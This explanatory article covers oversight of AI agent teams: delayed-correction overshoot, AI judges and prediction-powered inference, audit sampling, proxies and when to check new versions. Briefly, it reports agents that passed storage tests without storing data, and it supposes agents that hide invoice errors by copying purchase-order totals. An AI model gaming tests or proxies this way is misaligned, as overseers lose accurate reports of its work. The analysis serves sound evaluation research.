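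Delayed feedback makes a strong correction overshoot. Suppose every agent's forecast for one shop has been 100 tubs too high for some time, and each round the verifier removes half of the error it measured. With no delay, the error falls to 50, 25 and 12.5 tubs. With a delay of five rounds, it falls to 50 and then to zero, but the next four corrections are still based on the old error of 100, so each subtracts another 50 tubs. This leaves the forecast 200 tubs too low. It reaches 225 too low before the verifier's measurements reflect the change, then overshoots in the other direction, peaking at about 460 tubs too high. If the verifier removed only 20% per round with the same delay, the forecast would still overshoot, to 60 tubs too low and then 34 too high, but the swings would shrink.

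When faulty agents keep pushing, the error that averaging can't reduce settles at g/κ in a stable system, where g is the strength of the push and κ is the strength of the correction. Halving the correction therefore doubles the error that remains. If the agents also receive their neighbours' messages late, the stability limit applies to averaging and correction combined, which leaves less room for correction.

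### How well does the model describe language models?

Itkin first tested the formula in a simulation of ten agents and a verifier whose push was capped. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings began at the lowest tested strength above the predicted limit. The tested strengths were spaced about 3% of the limit apart, so the simulation confirms the mathematics fairly closely, but it involved no language models.

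A second experiment used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. A program that knew the right answer took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half of an earlier error and suggested the result. The agents had instructions to follow the suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge. Itkin compared a delay of zero, where the limit on k is 2, with a delay of five, where a k of 0.5 is well above the limit of 0.285. (A counting mistake in the program had mislabelled these delays as one and six.)

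For five of the six models, estimates varied more with the longer delay on all eight questions. With one Qwen model, the average standard deviation rose almost fivefold. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, showed no statistically significant increase. This analysis was exploratory. The original plan included only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount, but for two models no run with the short delay met that condition. Three of the other four showed a significant increase before adjustment for multiple tests. Since the program supplied the correction, the experiment shows that models can follow a delayed rule closely enough to reproduce its swings, but not that ordinary verifiers behave like the rule.

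A third experiment, which Itkin ran in September 2026, was closer to ordinary checking. Groups answered 400 factual questions, and each group had three agents and four other participants that always gave wrong answers. The verifier, another copy of the same model, read a short piece of evidence and commented either at once or after five rounds. Each run lasted 48 rounds, and Itkin measured how much the share of wrong answers varied over the last 24.

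The result was undetermined because the agents often declined to answer, and a missing answer is neither right nor wrong. Itkin calculated the smallest and largest change in variation that was possible if each unscored answer could count as either:

| Questions | Possible change with the longer delay |
|---|---|
| 200 from PsiloQA | −0.211 to +0.213 |
| 200 from TruthfulQA | −0.142 to +0.134 |

These ranges are wide, given that the standard deviation of a share can't exceed 0.5. The delay could have increased the variation, reduced it or left it unchanged. In a later analysis of the same data, agents on TruthfulQA declined to answer less often with the longer delay, by 1.2 percentage points, but there was no clear change in how often they were right.

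### A verifier that is always right

The model's most important assumption is that every correction points towards the truth and is proportional to the agent's old error. Real verifiers often miss errors. In tests by Andrade and colleagues, even GPT-5 accepted 22% of failed runs. A verifier can also push agents in the wrong direction. If it estimates that a shop needs 400 tubs when customers will want 600, prompt and gentle corrections will bring every agent smoothly to 400, and the system will be stable at the wrong number.

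Other assumptions limit which teams the formula describes. Influence between agents often runs mainly one way, for example from a planner to a coder. Many claims are also either true or false, so an agent that drops a false claim can't overshoot. Itkin shows that an error that can't fall below zero shrinks steadily to zero if nothing keeps adding to it, but can rise and fall repeatedly if faulty agents keep adding to it. The formula suits forecasts and budgets better, because correcting a number can overshoot in either direction.

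Overshoot also depends on whether the verifier tells agents how much to change the forecast or what the forecast should be. "Remove 50 tubs" is bad advice if another agent has already removed them, but "the forecast should be 400 tubs" stays valid as long as 400 is still the right number. The supermarket chain's verifier should therefore give its recommended figure and the version of the forecast it checked, so that an agent with a newer version can work out how much correction is still needed.

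## How can a few late verdicts correct many early ones?

Suppose the supermarket chain's agents also answer 10,000 customer complaints in a quarter. An AI judge reads every reply the same day and passes 82% of them. Two months later, when the outcome of each case is clear, experts review a random sample of 100 replies. The judge had passed 80 of these, but the experts pass only 65. Their verdicts come too late to help those 100 customers, but they show how far to trust the judge on the other 9,900 replies.

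### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. For a simple pass rate, it takes the judge's average on all the items and adds the average of label minus judgment on the labelled ones. With a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the estimate is

0.82 + (0.65 − 0.80) = 0.67

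The judge scored the labelled replies 15 points too high, so the method subtracts 15 points from the judge's overall score. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, which they call the difference estimator.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on the judge. Let s² be the variance of label minus judgment, t² the variance of the judgments, n the number of labelled items and N the number of judged ones. The standard error is

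√(s²/n + t²/N)

With 10,000 judgments the second term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. If the judge passed 20 replies that the experts failed, and failed 5 that they passed, then s² is 0.25 − 0.15², or 0.2275, and the standard error is 4.8 points. The experts' 65% alone has the same standard error, so the 10,000 judgments haven't made the estimate more precise.

A more accurate judge would make the corrected estimate much more precise. If the judge had wrongly passed only 7 of the labelled replies and wrongly failed 1, the experts would have passed 74 and the corrected estimate would be 76%. Its standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the labels alone. Without the judge, the chain would need about 250 labels for the same precision.

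A judge that is bad enough makes the estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight w between 0 and 1, which it chooses from the data:

labels' average + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items)

For the judge that disagrees with the experts on 25 replies, the best weight is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 66% with a standard error of 4.3 points, as if the chain had about 120 labels instead of 100. For a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, the weight falls to about zero.

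*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains two conditions for the correction that the data usually can't confirm. The labelled items must represent the rest, which a random draw ensures. The judge must also be independent of the labels. If the chain rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the experts' 100 verdicts, the judge will agree with those verdicts more than with others, and the correction will be too small. The chain needs one set of labels to improve the judge and another to correct it.

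### Why the saving is rarely more than half

The method works best when the judge is much more accurate than the system it judges, which is hard to arrange for the newest systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, even an unlimited number of judgments can multiply the value of the labels by at most

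1/(1 − ρ²)

They then considered a judge that is no more capable than the system, meaning its verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's work is. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 1/2, so using the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

If a judge's accuracy is no higher than the system's success rate, at least half of its rejections must be wrong. Both measures count the good items that the judge passes. The success rate also counts the good items it rejects, while accuracy also counts the bad items it rejects. The judge must therefore reject at least as many good items as bad ones.

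Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are good, and the judge rejects all 100 bad replies along with 100 good ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half the replies it rejects are good, and the experts still have to find out which. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as informative as 180 expert labels alone.

The limit applies to pass-or-fail labels on randomly chosen items and to estimates that are right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give a score between 0 and 1. The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the work. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the labels can be as useful as up to four times as many. Checking whether given values satisfy a logical formula is easier than finding values that do, but judging a forecast of July's demand is probably no easier than making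 one.

In practice the gains are often smaller. With the leading models of 2024 as judges, the best possible gain on exam questions and chatbot comparisons stayed below a factor of two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Later work gives little reason to expect more:

- In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found useful gains only from a ρ² of about 0.4, where the labels were worth about 1.5 times as many.
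- *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with ratings by workers. The judges explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, and using them brought no consistent gain in precision.
- *The RAT* (2026), which tested judges on systems that look up documents before they answer, found that the judges passed too many bad results. Large numbers of their verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human ones.

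Adding more judges is unlikely to help much, since Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A high agreement rate can also be misleading. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that passes 90% of them at random will agree with the experts 82% of the time and have the right average pass rate, but it is useless because its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (ρ is zero).

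### Which items should the experts label?

Random sampling is wasteful when faults are rare. If 1% of the work is faulty, a random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no faults. Wang shows that when the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is about as large as its error rate, detecting the gap takes at least roughly one divided by that rate in labels. An audit therefore needs more labels as the agents improve.

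Labeling only disputed work can find more mistakes per check, but it can't give the overall error rate. Suppose three AI reviewers all approve 9,000 of the chain's 10,000 invoices, and at least one reviewer objects to each of the other 1,000. If 2% of the approved invoices and 32% of the disputed ones are wrong, there are 180 + 320 = 500 wrong invoices, or 5% of the total. An accountant who checks 100 disputed invoices will find about 32 mistakes, compared with about five in a random sample of 100. But those labels don't show how many approved invoices are wrong. Applying the 32% rate to every invoice greatly overestimates the overall rate, and assuming that the approved invoices are all correct gives 3.2%, which is too low.

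Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, solve this by giving every item a known chance of selection and dividing by that chance afterwards. If the accountant checks 100 invoices from each group, every mistake among the approved invoices stands for 90 and every mistake among the disputed ones for 10. The accountant should find about 2 and 32, which gives

2 × 90 + 32 × 10 = 500

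The precision of this estimate depends on how the accountant divides 200 checks between the groups:

| Disputed invoices checked | Approved invoices checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random sample) | About 180 | 1.5 points |
| 54 (best division) | 146 | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 points |
| 180 | 20 | 2.8 points |

Even the best division of checks assigns most of them to invoices that every reviewer approved. With only 20 checks on those invoices, the accountant has a two-in-three chance of finding no mistakes and reporting about 3.2%. Finding a single mistake would raise that figure by 4.5 percentage points.

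The same thing can happen when a model chooses which items to label by its own uncertainty. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used post-election survey data to estimate approval of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained their model on little data, and its uncertainty was a poor guide to where it might be wrong. Labelling the people it was unsure about gave a less precise estimate than labelling people at random. Mixing the two methods, in proportions that depended on how well the model's uncertainty matched its errors, did better than either. This matters for AI judges because language models are often overconfident.

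For high-stakes items, the main aim is to prevent harm, so the chain can check every invoice above $10,000 and randomly sample the rest. Each large invoice then represents only itself in the overall estimate, which remains unbiased.

Late outcomes that arrive by themselves are the most misleading labels. An overpayment that the supplier never reports will never get a label, and no weighting can make up for that. Song and colleagues found that when the missing labels depend on the outcome itself, every method they compared was biased, including using the labels alone. The chain should therefore sample invoices at random when the agents process them and check the outcome of each one, whether or not anybody complains.

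How many items to label depends on the price. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the best share for a random sample. Let r be the judge's price divided by the expert's, m the average squared difference between judge and expert, and v the variance of the experts' verdicts. The best share to label is

√(r × m/(v − m))

Suppose an expert's review of a customer reply costs $2 and the judge's costs 2 cents. For the judge that disagrees with the experts on 8% of replies, the formula gives the share that experts should review as 8.4%, or about one in twelve. A budget of $2,000 then pays for about 10,600 judgments and 890 expert labels, with a standard error of 1.0 point. Spending the whole budget on 1,000 expert labels would give a standard error of 1.4 points. For the judge that disagrees on 25%, m is larger than v, so the chain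 should spend everything on experts. The chain needs some labels to estimate m and v before it can plan the rest.

### When an early signal stands in for a late outcome

The chain can also use an early signal as a proxy, a substitute for an outcome that it will learn only later. One proxy for wrong invoices is a mismatch between the total the agents enter and the original purchase order. Suppose a full check of last year's invoices showed mismatches in 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. If 5.9% of this month's invoices have a mismatch, the estimated share of wrong invoices is

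(0.059 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It needs no labels from this month, but it assumes that the 80% and the 2% haven't changed. When the signal comes before the outcome, as when a shop's May sales are used to predict its July sales, the assumption is instead that the chance of each July result for a given May result hasn't changed.

Optimising against the proxy can break this condition. Suppose developers instruct the agents to reduce mismatches. The agents might read the invoices more carefully, which would reduce mistakes too. Or they might enter the total from the purchase order whenever the two differ, even if the supplier delivered less than the chain had ordered. Mismatches might then appear in only 20% of the wrong invoices. If 5% of invoices are still wrong, the mismatch rate falls to 2.9%, and the formula gives

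(0.029 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.012

The share of wrong invoices seems to have fallen from 5% to 1.2%, although the agents make as many mistakes as before. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Similarly, the agents that built the key-value store passed every test of stored data without storing the data.

A new version of the system can break a proxy even if nobody has optimised against it. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank systems in exactly the wrong order if they are all better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and scores other models by how often they agree with it. Two models get the same 80 right and also answer some of the other 20 correctly:

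| Model | Right answers | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |

Model B loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't improve so neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues had a model with 79% accuracy score ten leading models on exam questions, their order also changed considerably. The judge's error on an old version therefore can't reliably be used to correct its scores for a new one, so each version needs its own labels.

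Fresh labels also allow a more precise method, prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example of the customer replies, the less accurate judge passed 60 of the 65 good replies and 20 of the 35 bad ones, and its overall pass rate was 82%. These figures give a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 71%, with a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 4.8 for prediction-powered inference. The error is larger because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad replies, which is 0.35, and this magnifies every chance error almost threefold.

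Labels go out of date even when the version stays the same, because suppliers, customers and prices change. Wang estimates how long an audit remains valid by dividing the tolerable error by the rate at which error grows. If the judge overscores by one more point each month and the chain can accept three points of error, the chain needs new labels every three months. It can slow the growth in error by keeping some signals out of the agents' instructions and tests, so that nobody optimises against them.

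### Check now or wait?

For a single invoice, an early check pays off if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its price. The same comparison can decide whether to check a new version of the agents or wait for complaints. It uses these quantities:

- q is the chance that the version is bad.
- c is the catch rate, the share of bad versions that the check detects.
- L is the loss that a bad version would cause between the check and the late verdict.
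- K is the cost of the check.
- a is the share of good versions that the check rejects by mistake, and F is the cost of each such false alarm.

The chain should check now if

qcL > K + (1 − q)aF

Suppose one new version in ten raises the share of wrong invoices from 5% to 15%. At 100 invoices a day, a bad version makes ten extra mistakes a day. Each mistake costs the chain $40 that it never recovers. Complaints would reveal the problem after 30 days.

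An accountant can check all 100 invoices from the first day for $200 and finds 80% of the mistakes, which means about 4 with a good version and 12 with a bad one. If the chain withdraws the version whenever the accountant finds at least eight, it catches 92% of bad versions and withdraws 5% of good ones. Each false alarm costs $500 in extra work. The check can prevent the losses of the remaining 29 days:

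L = 29 × 10 × $40 = $11,600

qcL = 0.1 × 0.92 × $11,600 = $1,067

K + (1 − q)aF = $200 + 0.9 × 0.05 × $500 = $223

The check is worth almost five times its cost. If complaints revealed the problem after five days, L would be only $1,600 and the expected saving $147, so the chain should wait. Checking and waiting cost the same when the late verdict comes about a week after the launch.

An AI judge could do the check for $2 instead of $200, but the chain would need to know the judge's catch rate, c, for this kind of fault. If the judge misreads the same invoices as the agents, c is close to zero and the check is of little use even at $2.
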